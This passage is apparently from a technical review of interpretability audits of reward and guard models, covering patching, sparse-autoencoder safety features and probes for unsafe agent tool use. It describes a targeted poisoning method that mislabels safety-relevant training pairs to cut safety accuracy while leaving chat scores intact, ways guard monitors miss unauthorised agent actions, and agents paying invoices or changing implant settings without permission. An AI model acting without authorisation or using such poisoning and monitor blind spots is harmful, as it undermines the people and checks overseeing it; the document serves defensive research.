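In Skywork, preferences form in roughly the last tenth of the network in every category. In ArmoRM, they form earlier on average, and the point where they form varies much more from pair to pair. The calculation left out ArmoRM's gate, so the gate can't explain these differences, although Nadaf sees them as a sign of the gate and ArmoRM's many objectives. Training the gate or the nineteen scores can't have changed the intermediate states either, because ArmoRM's developers froze the network first.

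Noise could also explain these depths. ArmoRM's four depths are in the same order as its four gaps, and the smallest gap has the earliest depth. When the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it, so the lens shows an early preference. Four categories are too few to prove this, but repeating the calculation on only the pairs with large gaps would test it.

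Nadaf also listed the ten parts with the largest contributions in each category and compared the lists. His measure of overlap divides the number of parts that two lists share by the number that appear in either. It ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork, which means that any two lists shared nine or ten of their ten parts. For ArmoRM it ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared parts. (Two lists drawn at random from 65 parts would share one or two.)

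He concludes that Skywork uses the same parts for every category and that ArmoRM uses more specialised ones. He may be right, but the comparison lacks a baseline. If two random halves of the safety pairs also produced lists that shared only seven parts, ArmoRM's lower overlap would be mostly noise.

The last layer's MLP was among the top ten parts for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three larger categories, in both models. For ArmoRM on safety pairs, the next most frequent part was the MLP in layer 12, much earlier in the network, which made the top ten for 139 of 200 pairs. That MLP wasn't among the three most frequent parts for helpfulness or correctness, so it would be a natural place to start looking for something specific to safety.

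### Attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf also used activation patching to test which parts the score depends on. He took the first pair from each of the three larger categories and ran the preferred answer 64 times. Each time he replaced the output of one attention part or MLP with its output from the rejected answer's run, and recorded how much the score changed. He then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the size of each part's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

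| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These correlations would be close to +1 if attribution were a good guide to what the score depends on. On the safety pair, neither model's correlation differs detectably from zero. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching had the largest effects at the first layer's MLP (30.31), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first layer's attention (6.09).

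On the library's download page, Nadaf therefore advises people to explore with attribution and confirm important claims with patching. This is sensible, although he acknowledges that one pair per category can't show how the two rankings relate in general. The page's summary that the correlations are "never positive" is true of the two averages but not of ArmoRM's individual results.

### How a large contributor can be dispensable

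Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score, and a later part B raises the total to 3 if it is lower. Normally, B adds nothing. Both parts rely on an early part E, which does not add to the score directly.

| Removed | Its contribution | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | −3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 3 | −3 |

Attribution picks out A, while removing one part at a time picks out E. A can be dispensable only if a later part changes its contribution when A is removed. Simple duplication wouldn't be enough. If A and B each always added 3, removing A would lower the score by 3, because the head adds the contributions.

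Language models do contain parts that respond in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that such self-repair can make a part look less important than it is, and that direct attribution becomes less reliable for parts further from the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding the backups by removing a chosen set of parts and then testing which of the remaining parts have become important. In the example above, removing A would reveal B.

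### A problem with the last layer

Nadaf reports that the late MLPs with the largest contributions to Skywork's score had patching effects near zero. Redundancy can't explain this for the last MLP, which made the largest contribution, because only the normalisation and the head come after it, and no later part can compensate. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two answers, apart from the effect of normalisation.

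The way the library handles answers of different lengths may be responsible. According to the appendix, it copies activations position by position, from the first token to the end of the shorter text. If the preferred text has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 250, the library replaces the activations at tokens 1 to 250 but not at 251 to 300. The head uses only the activation at token 300. Patching the last MLP has no effect because its output at the patched tokens never reaches token 300. Patching the first layer has a large effect because 31 later layers can carry the change forward.

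If the preferred text is the shorter one, its last token receives a patch from somewhere in the middle of the rejected answer, but attribution always compares last token with last token. The two methods therefore measure different changes, and a low correlation between them is little evidence about redundancy. Printing the answer lengths for the three pairs, and patching only the last token in the late layers, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

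*Alignment is Localized* (2025) avoids the problem by running the same text through a language model before and after preference training, so that every position holds the same word in both runs. It then swaps one layer's activations between the two versions. An auditor could do this with ArmoRM's network and the original Llama, but the result would show what preference training changed, not what distinguishes two answers.

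### Patches that create unnatural states

Copying by position also creates combinations that never occur in normal use. At a given position, the preferred answer might have "doctor" where the rejected answer has "because". After the patch, the state holds the embedding of "doctor" plus the first MLP's output for "because". This mismatch could explain why the first layer's MLP had an effect of 30.31. For helpfulness pairs, replacing the preferred answer with the rejected one changes Skywork's score by 6.4 on average. Nadaf doesn't give the gap for this particular pair, but an effect nearly five times the average suggests that the patched state was unlike those either answer produces.

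Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this risk is general. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also measured such shifts in three common intervention methods, including ones that predicted the model's behaviour accurately.

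An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which it does matter. The network adds up three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural class-A inputs activate only unit 1 or unit 2, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state makes the score positive. In one of the two cases they work through, the whole score then comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the result doesn't show that the network uses this difference to recognise class A.

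They recommend reporting how far patched states move from natural ones and testing each patch in several contexts. They don't have a general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

*reward-lens* includes a detector based on their work, but its default threshold looks wrong. The detector measures how far a patched activation lies from natural ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in every direction, and flags anything above 2. That limit would be reasonable for a single number, but a natural activation made up of 4,096 normally distributed numbers has a distance of about √4096 = 64, so the detector would flag practically everything. It also labels a flagged patch harmful when the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original gap, so the parts that matter most would be the most likely to be labeled harmful.

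### Directions trained to have large effects

Nadaf patched whole parts. Auditors often want something more specific, such as the one direction in a state that carries safety. A popular way to find it is to train a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that these trained directions often change the output more than replacing the entire state does.

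Their two-dimensional example shows how patching part of a state can have more effect than patching all of it. Switching inputs changes the state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the state's two numbers, so replacing the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The extra effect comes from the second number, which switching inputs does not change.

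If θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction the output reads, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is approximately

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a typical angle of 79.7° just before the output, which gives a factor of about 3.3. For directions trained with the usual objective, the median effect across many tasks was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole state's effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects, the trained directions came within a median of 3.0% of it. So the training objective produces most of the excess.

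They suggest always replacing the whole state at the same place too, and reporting the trained direction's effect as a multiple of the whole state's effect. If replacing the whole state has no effect, the trained direction's effect isn't evidence that the network uses that place. Their experiments used ordinary language models, but the geometry also applies to a linear reward head. There an auditor can avoid training a direction, because patching the final state along the head's own weights has the same effect as replacing the whole state (again apart from normalisation).

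Untrained patches can also overshoot, so a large effect from one part, like the 30.31 above, is possible without any trained direction. In one small language model, replacing the complete states at two words of a film review changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the whole input did.

Nadaf added directions for concepts such as agreement and confidence to the state and measured the reward. Skywork's reward rose in a straight line, which he reads as causal evidence about how the model represents concepts. But by default the library adds the direction after the final layer, where only the normalisation and a linear head remain, and the arithmetic of those two steps already produces a nearly straight line. This matches his figures, in which the slope for each of the six concepts is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept direction and w. The experiment therefore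 provides almost no information beyond those cosines.

### What patching costs

Patching all 64 parts for one pair took Nadaf about 30 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while attribution took about 10 seconds. At that rate, patching 200 safety pairs would take 100 GPU-hours. Patching each attention head separately would take over eight hours per pair, because these networks have 32 heads per layer, which makes 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs to test.

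These figures probably overstate what the method needs. According to the download page, the method runs the network about twice per part, or 128 times in total, which comes to 14 seconds per run. An A100 can normally process a few hundred tokens with a model of this size in well under a second. Saving the rejected answer's activations once, instead of recomputing them for every part, would also halve the number of runs.

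Linear heads reduce the compute needed even further. Each patched run produces a final state, and multiplying it by ArmoRM's 19 × 4,096 weights gives the change in all nineteen scores at once. The same 100 GPU-hours would cover every score, while separate experiments would take 1,900. The saving is smaller if each score needs its own test pairs, which a careful safety audit would probably require.

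Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the patching effects together, which takes less compute than patching each part separately. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are. Each of ArmoRM's scores would need its own backward pass. An auditor could use these estimates to choose ten promising parts and then patch only those. Patching ten parts on 200 pairs would take about 16 hours at Nadaf's speed.

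### Bias tests with one to three pairs

The patching comparison used so few pairs because patching takes a lot of compute. The library's tests for bias take little compute, but Nadaf ran them on even less data. Each test compares a neutral answer with a biased version, such as one that is longer or more flattering. He used three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy (flattering agreement with a user's false claim), and one for repetition.

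He reports the results as Cohen's d, here the average change in reward divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With only two pairs, d is almost meaningless. Suppose flattery lowers the reward by 5.0 in one pair and 5.5 in the other. The average change is −5.25, the standard deviation is 0.35, and d is about −15. If the changes are −1 and −9.5 instead, the average is the same but d is about −0.9. The values for sycophancy, −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM, may be so large only because the two pairs happened to give similar results. Repetition has a single pair, so there is no spread to divide by, and the library reports infinity.

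The tests suggest that Skywork penalises length, confidence and sycophancy. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues systematically measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per test. At the library's stated speed, testing that many would still take far less time than patching a few dozen pairs.

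## Features behind safety scores, and conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Whole layers and MLPs are coarse units for a safety audit, because a single MLP may respond to threats, apologies and punctuation. A sparse autoencoder can split a layer's activations into much smaller pieces. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used one to look for the features behind a reward model's safety judgements.

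### Finding features that separate safe answers from unsafe ones

They first trained two reward models, built on Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of answers from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Each model gives an answer a single score, with no separate score for safety.

They then trained an autoencoder on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. It has 16,384 features and keeps only the 64 most active at a time. Because safety text is scarce, they trained it first on 100 million tokens of general web text, then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

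To find candidates, the researchers added up each feature's activation over all the chosen answers (h_i⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h_i⁻), and calculated

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rare features from getting extreme scores. Suppose C is 100. A feature with h⁺ = 300 and h⁻ = 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4, while a rare feature with h⁺ = 2 and h⁻ = 0 scores about 0.02. Without C, the rare feature would get the maximum score of 1.

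A feature can get a large score without being related to safety. Since h⁺ and h⁻ are totals, a feature that marks the ends of sentences would get a positive score if the chosen answers had more sentences. Shi and colleagues therefore gave the language model GPT-4o examples of text that activated the highest-ranked features and asked it to rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features rated 5. On 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed from them by more than two points.

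The scale gives a 5 both to features for unsafe content and to features for refusals, so the rating doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers used the sign of s_i to tell them apart, counting positive features as safe and negative ones as unsafe. The signs don't always match GPT-4o's explanations. Feature 1472 has the highest s_i, 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen answers as in rejected ones, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. Feature 11702 has a negative sign, but its explanation is about avoiding harm and promoting respect. Feature 1472 may detect a harmful topic, which a refusal also mentions, or its explanation may be wrong.

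### Changing the training data

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score every training pair by how much safer the chosen answer looked than the rejected one. They then altered small parts of the data and trained new reward models.

In the poisoning test, they deliberately mislabelled pairs selected with the help of these scores. For comparison, they also mislabelled random pairs, and pairs selected by the gap between the original reward model's scores for the two answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench with 5% of the pairs mislabelled.

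| Selection of mislabelled pairs | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mislabelled | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

When the researchers used the features to select pairs, accuracy on safety fell by about 20 points, while accuracy on chat stayed the same or rose slightly. Mislabelling even 0.5% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. When the researchers instead selected pairs using ratings from the language model GPT-4o-mini, safety accuracy hardly changed. The features therefore help to identify the pairs that teach a reward model about safety, and they contain information that the ratings missed.

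However, these results don't show that the original reward model uses the features to compute its score. The new models were trained from Llama, and the features were used only to select their training data. It would help to run another control using 32 features with large values of s_i but low safety ratings. If these worked equally well, GPT-4o's ratings would be adding nothing.

The denoising test removed the pairs with the lowest scores, where the rejected answer often looked safer than the chosen one. Removing 4% of the data gave the best results, raising safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so these gains are about 14 and 12 pairs. Accuracy also rose at the other four removal levels, but some changes to the autoencoder's settings turned the gain into a small loss. For removing 8% of the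 larger model's data, the paper gives 95.95% in one place and 94.83% in another. The benefit may be real, but it is about the same size as the noise.

Some of the low-scoring pairs also had correct labels. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and annotators preferred useful writing advice to a refusal. Removing many pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour refusing harmless requests. RewardBench includes 250 safety pairs that test for this problem, but Shi and colleagues report only overall safety accuracy. Reporting results on those 250 pairs separately would show whether denoising made the problem worse.

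A small additional experiment tested whether one feature affects the score. The researchers multiplied the activation of feature 3389 by five. GPT-4o had associated this feature with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs, so the safety scores depend on this feature. The chat result is less informative because the feature is mostly inactive there, and multiplying zero by five has no effect. An auditor would next amplify the feature in refusals of harmless requests. If their scores also rose, the feature would be raising the scores of refusals whether or not the request was harmful.

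### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

Few auditors can inspect thousands of features by hand, so most rely on short labels that a language model writes from examples. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined labels for publicly available autoencoder features in Llama 3.1. One feature was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fired strongly on a camera's exposure setting. Another, labelled "references to coffee", fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this second feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead.

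The second case shows why a causal test needs varied inputs. Suppressing the feature in sentences about coffee would probably have reduced mentions of coffee and seemed to confirm the label. The funeral sentence showed that the feature responds to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and also found features whose labels fit well, so we can't tell from their work how common labeling errors are.

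In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. To check each label, they had a language model use it to predict where the feature would fire, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. The average correlation was 0.33 for labels written by DeepSeek-R1, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a feature's activity. Weng and colleagues consider a label interpretable to people if its correlation is above 0.2, which is a generous standard for a label that an auditor might use as evidence of safety.

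### One label on 101 features

A label can also be accurate but fail to distinguish a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed the labels experts wrote for 722 features in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. (The stated counts for the two models, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, add up to 746, not 722.) The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other.

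McCann measures how much uncertainty remains after someone reads a label. If n_a features have label a, out of N features in total, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

H = Σ_a (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

For example, suppose four of eight features share a label and the other four have unique ones. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits. After reading the label, H = (4/8) × 2 = 1 bit remains, so the labels provide the other 2. For the 722 features, identifying one takes 9.5 bits, and 2.85 remain after reading the label, which is like choosing among about seven features.

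The usual way of scoring labels doesn't measure this. A language model reads the label and some text and predicts whether the feature fires, and the label's score depends on how often the prediction is right. McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same score if they fire on exactly the same test texts. The proof covers only this case, in which the test texts can't distinguish the two features. When the firing patterns differ, this scoring can penalise a vague label, but only if the test includes texts where the label fits and the feature doesn't fire. Random text seldom includes many of these.

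McCann proposes adding a discrimination score. For a feature f, the auditor finds the k features whose firing overlaps most with f's. For each of these neighbours g, the auditor collects texts t_f on which only f fires and texts t_g on which only g fires. A language model J then estimates from f's label how likely the feature is to fire on each text:

D(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P[J(t_f) > J(t_g)]

A score of 1 means the label always separates f from its neighbours, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each takes about 32 times as much computation as ordinary scoring.

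A simpler correction divides the ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features are labelled "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 becomes 0.95/101, or about 0.009. This correction is too crude to rely on, because it penalises a model for representing the same concept in several layers, which may be useful, and anyone could avoid the penalty by adding a different word to each label.

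This matters for safety because different mechanisms can easily produce similar labels. Suppose one feature detects dangerous requests and another detects the wording of refusals. The two fire together in most safety data, so a language model might label both "refusal of dangerous requests". The discrimination test would use two texts, a dangerous request that was answered and a harmless request that was refused. The label describes neither text accurately, so its score would probably be close to 0.5, and the auditor would know not to trust it. An auditor could run this test on all 32 of Shi and colleagues' features.

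The experts' labels are mostly about grammar, and McCann didn't test any machine-written ones. His prediction that machine-written labels would overlap even more is plausible, but they are often longer, so exact repeats may be rarer even when the meanings are the same. Weng and colleagues' map of adult-content features repeats some labels, such as "adult content tags", but it combines several autoencoders, so some repeats may be a single feature that several autoencoders found.

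### Reward models trained on one objective or both

Training a separate model for each objective avoids some of the problems with labels, because the auditor knows what data each model learned from. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) did this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, using the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf. They trained reward models from six small language models, three versions each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Each was trained on helpfulness only, harmlessness only and both, with three random seeds per combination, giving 54 reward models.

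In all six cases, the mixed model was less accurate on its held-out pairs than either single-objective model was on its own. If combining the data had cost nothing, the mixed model's accuracy should have been somewhere between the other two. The benchmark results are more complicated:

| Task | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
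| Refuse offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest: refuse harmful requests | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest: answer harmless requests that sound harmful | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Recognise the more helpful answer (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |

Joint training greatly reduced accuracy on dangerous requests but didn't affect the easy helpfulness task. The two XSTest rows show that the harmlessness-only model prefers refusals almost everywhere, including where they are wrong, so it isn't a good judge of harm. Average accuracy across the two rows is 51% for helpfulness only, 52% for harmlessness only and 75% for both, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, joint training made the models much better at identifying which requests to refuse.

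Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the harmlessness-only models did better than the other two on pairs where a superficially helpful answer is wrong. They interpret this as robustness. A simpler explanation is that these models prefer whichever answer looks less helpful, which would help on misleading pairs and account for the 17.8% on the easy pairs.

Their measure of what joint training loses has a similar problem. It is the share of cases the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one single-objective model got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. But if one model always refuses and another always answers, one of the two will be right in every case, so a single model would have to be perfect to match the pair.

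### Neurons for each objective

To find the components behind each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova measured the average activation of every neuron (a single unit inside an MLP) on that objective's data, then set the most active 10% to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 13 points on average. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

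They conclude that each group of neurons supports its own objective and often suppresses the other. The results could also reflect less specific damage. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on the XSTest requests to refuse, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the requests to answer. Both results moved towards 50%, as they would if removing the neurons had weakened the model's preferences in general. Removing random neurons had less effect, but random neurons are also less active. The effect also varied a lot between models. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 24 points on harmlessness tasks, while the largest GPT-2 model hardly changed.

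The lists for the two objectives overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. The paper also reports that the shared neurons make up less than 5% of the network. These figures conflict if each list contains 10% of the neurons, because a 50% overlap would mean that 6.7% are shared. With lists of that size, if fewer than 5% are shared, the overlap is below 33%, which is at most slightly above the random level.

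In the mixed models, zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing neurons that appear on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. An overlap of 50% would make the shared group twice as large as either of the others, so part of this difference may be due to group size. Zeroing equal numbers of equally active neurons would be a fairer comparison.

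Tanwar and Atanasova then patched the shared neurons in the mixed model with activations from each single-objective model. They scored each task +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04, compared with 0.09. This is some evidence that the same neurons promote refusing in one single-objective model and answering in the other, but nearly all of it comes from the eight harmlessness tasks.

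### Divergence or competition

In this study, the drop from 95.8% to 41.6% on dangerous requests shows a conflict between two objectives that share one output. It does not show divergence, which would require a harmlessness signal that tracked harm before the training changed. The harmlessness-only score mostly tracked refusal, and the mixed score was never meant to measure harmlessness alone.

Helpfulness and harmlessness may compete for limited capacity, but this is less certain. If they do, larger models should lose less when trained on both. This holds for SmolLM2, where the mixed model fell short of the average of the two single-objective models by 6.0 points in the smallest version, 4.0 in the middle one and 1.0 in the largest. In GPT-2, however, the largest version lost the most.

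Two properties of the data could also explain the result. One part of hh-rlhf ranks answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and the mixed model gets no indication of which rule applies. If two similar prompts have opposite labels, extra neurons won't resolve the contradiction. Also, only about a quarter of the pairs concern harmlessness, which alone could tilt the mixed model towards answering. Training on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs would test the effect of the proportions. Giving the mixed model two heads (ArmoRM has nineteen) would test the effect of forcing both objectives into one score. If the two heads matched the single-objective models, that would show that the shared neurons have enough capacity for both objectives.

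An auditor could test for divergence directly by training a reward model first on harmlessness data and then on helpfulness data. At each stage, the auditor would compare the model's internal harm signal with human harm ratings, using pairs that include both refusals of harmless requests and answers to dangerous ones. If the score stopped tracking harm but a refitted probe could still detect it, the second round of training would have changed how the model uses the information without erasing it.

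## Harm that language models encode but their safety outputs do not report

A network can encode information about a kind of harm that its safety score misses. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found this in guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Guard models usually screen users' messages and chatbots' replies, but Jiao and Anderson tested them on agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, databases and payment systems.

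An agent can do harm without any single message looking harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are right, and every message reads like ordinary office work, but the user never authorised a payment. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use. They distinguish it from harmful content, such as instructions for arming a drone, where the harm is visible in the text.

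### Pairs that differ only in a tool's description

The data for unsafe tool use consist of 180 pairs of recorded action sequences from the TraceSafe benchmark. The two sequences in each pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that this action calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe description names the tool's inputs "username" and "password" and explains them. The unsafe one names them "u" and "p" without explanation, so nothing indicates which input is for the password.

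The 258 pairs for harmful content come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations with agents. The two members of each pair share a scenario and a set of tools, but only one contains harmful content.

A guard model gives its verdict as a word, so its output score is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". Jiao and Anderson measured how often the unsafe member of a pair got the higher score, where guessing gives 0.5. They then repeated the test with an internal score. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the unsafe and safe members' last-token states to get a direction, then scored the members of new pairs by how far their states lay along it.

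On tool use, the outputs of all three guards did no better than guessing, while the internal direction ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and 98% in the general-purpose models they are built on. On harmful content, the guards' outputs got more than 70% right.

A control strengthens the tool-use result. Jiao and Anderson applied the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls. In Qwen3-4B, one of the general-purpose models, the direction ranked the unsafe version above the safe one in 98.1% of pairs, but it ranked the control above the safe version in only 54.4%, close to chance. The direction therefore responds to the description of the tool in use rather than to a bad description anywhere in the list.

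It is less clear whether the direction responds to danger. A direction that detects "the tool just called has a poor description" would pass all of these tests. TraceSafe defines a missing description as a hazard, and nobody reran the agents to see whether anything went wrong. A guard's developers could reasonably argue that logging in through a badly documented tool isn't unsafe. A better test would use pairs modelled on the invoice, where the payment is the same in both members and only the user's authorisation differs.

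### Why the label misses it

A guard model's output score is a fixed weighted sum of its final state, score = w · h. Suppose w = (1, 0) and, for a pair of inputs, the safe one gives h = (2, 1) and the unsafe one gives h = (2, 4). Both score 2 because w gives no weight to the second number, which is the only one that distinguishes them.

Jiao and Anderson compared w with the two harm directions in each guard's final layer. They found that w aligned with the harmful-content direction well beyond what two random directions would, but hardly at all with the tool-use direction. They describe this finding as geometric, not causal. It nearly restates the failure, because the average score gap between the members of a pair is the dot product of w and the average difference between their states. The tool-use signal also peaks in the middle layers and weakens towards the last, so some of it is lost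 before the guard computes its label.

This is not divergence, since no one has shown that an earlier version of these guards produced output that tracked unsafe tool use. The general-purpose models already encoded the difference, and guard training failed to connect it to the label. The results also do not show whether a guard uses the information for anything else. Adding the tool-use direction to a guard's middle layers and checking whether the label changes would test that.

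### Reading the state instead of the label

Jiao and Anderson then built a detector, TACIT, which reads a model's internal state and ignores its words. The simplest version is a linear probe:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u·x + c))

Here x combines the last token's state with the average state over all tokens, both from layer 22 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Only u and c are trainable, with 5,121 parameters between them. A stronger version combines selected values from many layers. Both versions used 9,487 action sequences from six benchmarks, with one-fifth held out for testing.

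The scores in the table below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of verdicts for a class that are right) and recall (the share of cases in that class that the detector finds). All results use the Qwen3-4B family.

| System | TraceSafe | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, as released | 34.7 | 38.4 |
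| Qwen3Guard, threshold refitted | 64.9 | 54.4 |
| AgentDoG, as released | 44.7 | 62.3 |
| AgentDoG, threshold refitted | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Linear probe | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Multi-layer readout | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Full safety fine-tuning | 89.6 | 84.2 |
| Linear probe on the fine-tuned model | 89.7 | 84.3 |

Qwen3Guard's score of 34.7 is roughly what it would get by calling every sequence safe, and it detected fewer than 1% of the unsafe ones. Moving its threshold nearly doubles the score, so part of this apparent failure comes from setting the threshold badly. Its output therefore contains some information about TraceSafe's twelve kinds of hazard, even though it fails on the two kinds in the matched pairs.

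The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison for the probe than the released guards, because the guards were not trained on these benchmarks and the probe was. Jiao and Anderson trained all the weights of Qwen3-4B on the same data to write "safe" or "unsafe". Its average score was 3.5 points higher than the linear probe's and 2.0 points lower than the multi-layer readout's. The readout's score has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning scored slightly higher, at 85.8 against 85.4. The probe took 0.36 hours to train, while fine-tuning took 2.11 hours.

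The last row of the table is the most informative about the failure. Once the model has been fine-tuned on suitable labels, a linear probe on its internal state gains almost nothing over its own output. The best layer for the probe also moved, from 22 to 33 in Qwen3-4B and from 16 to 32 in Llama. Fine-tuning seems to have carried the information forward to layers where it could affect the output label. The released guards probably miss unsafe tool use because their training data lacked labels for such cases, rather than because a one-word verdict can't express it.

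TACIT has its own timing problem, because it can give a high score before an agent has done anything. In one test case, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. TACIT scored the request alone at 0.81 and the unauthorised change at 0.90, so most of the score seems to come from the topic. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have stopped the agent at the request, even when it was about to ask permission.

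### Seven kinds of harm during training

The models the guards were trained from already encoded the tool-use difference before any guard training, which raises the question of when a model starts to encode harm. In the technical report *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven kinds of harm through 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. The report is unreviewed, and LessWrong's automated moderation rejected an earlier version of it, as it did the ArmoRM audit.

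The seven kinds come from BeaverTails: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each one, Maruyama and Pace took 1,000 harmful prompts and compared them with harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The direction for harm k at checkpoint t is

v_k,t = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

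with all states taken from layer 15. They then measured how well each direction separated up to 150 new harmful prompts from new Alpaca prompts.

The directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts at initialisation, before the model had learned anything, with an AUROC of about 0.9. An untrained network still turns each word into its own random list of numbers, and requests about drugs or weapons use different words from requests for recipes, so the directions can separate the prompts by vocabulary. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near 1 for violence and privacy.

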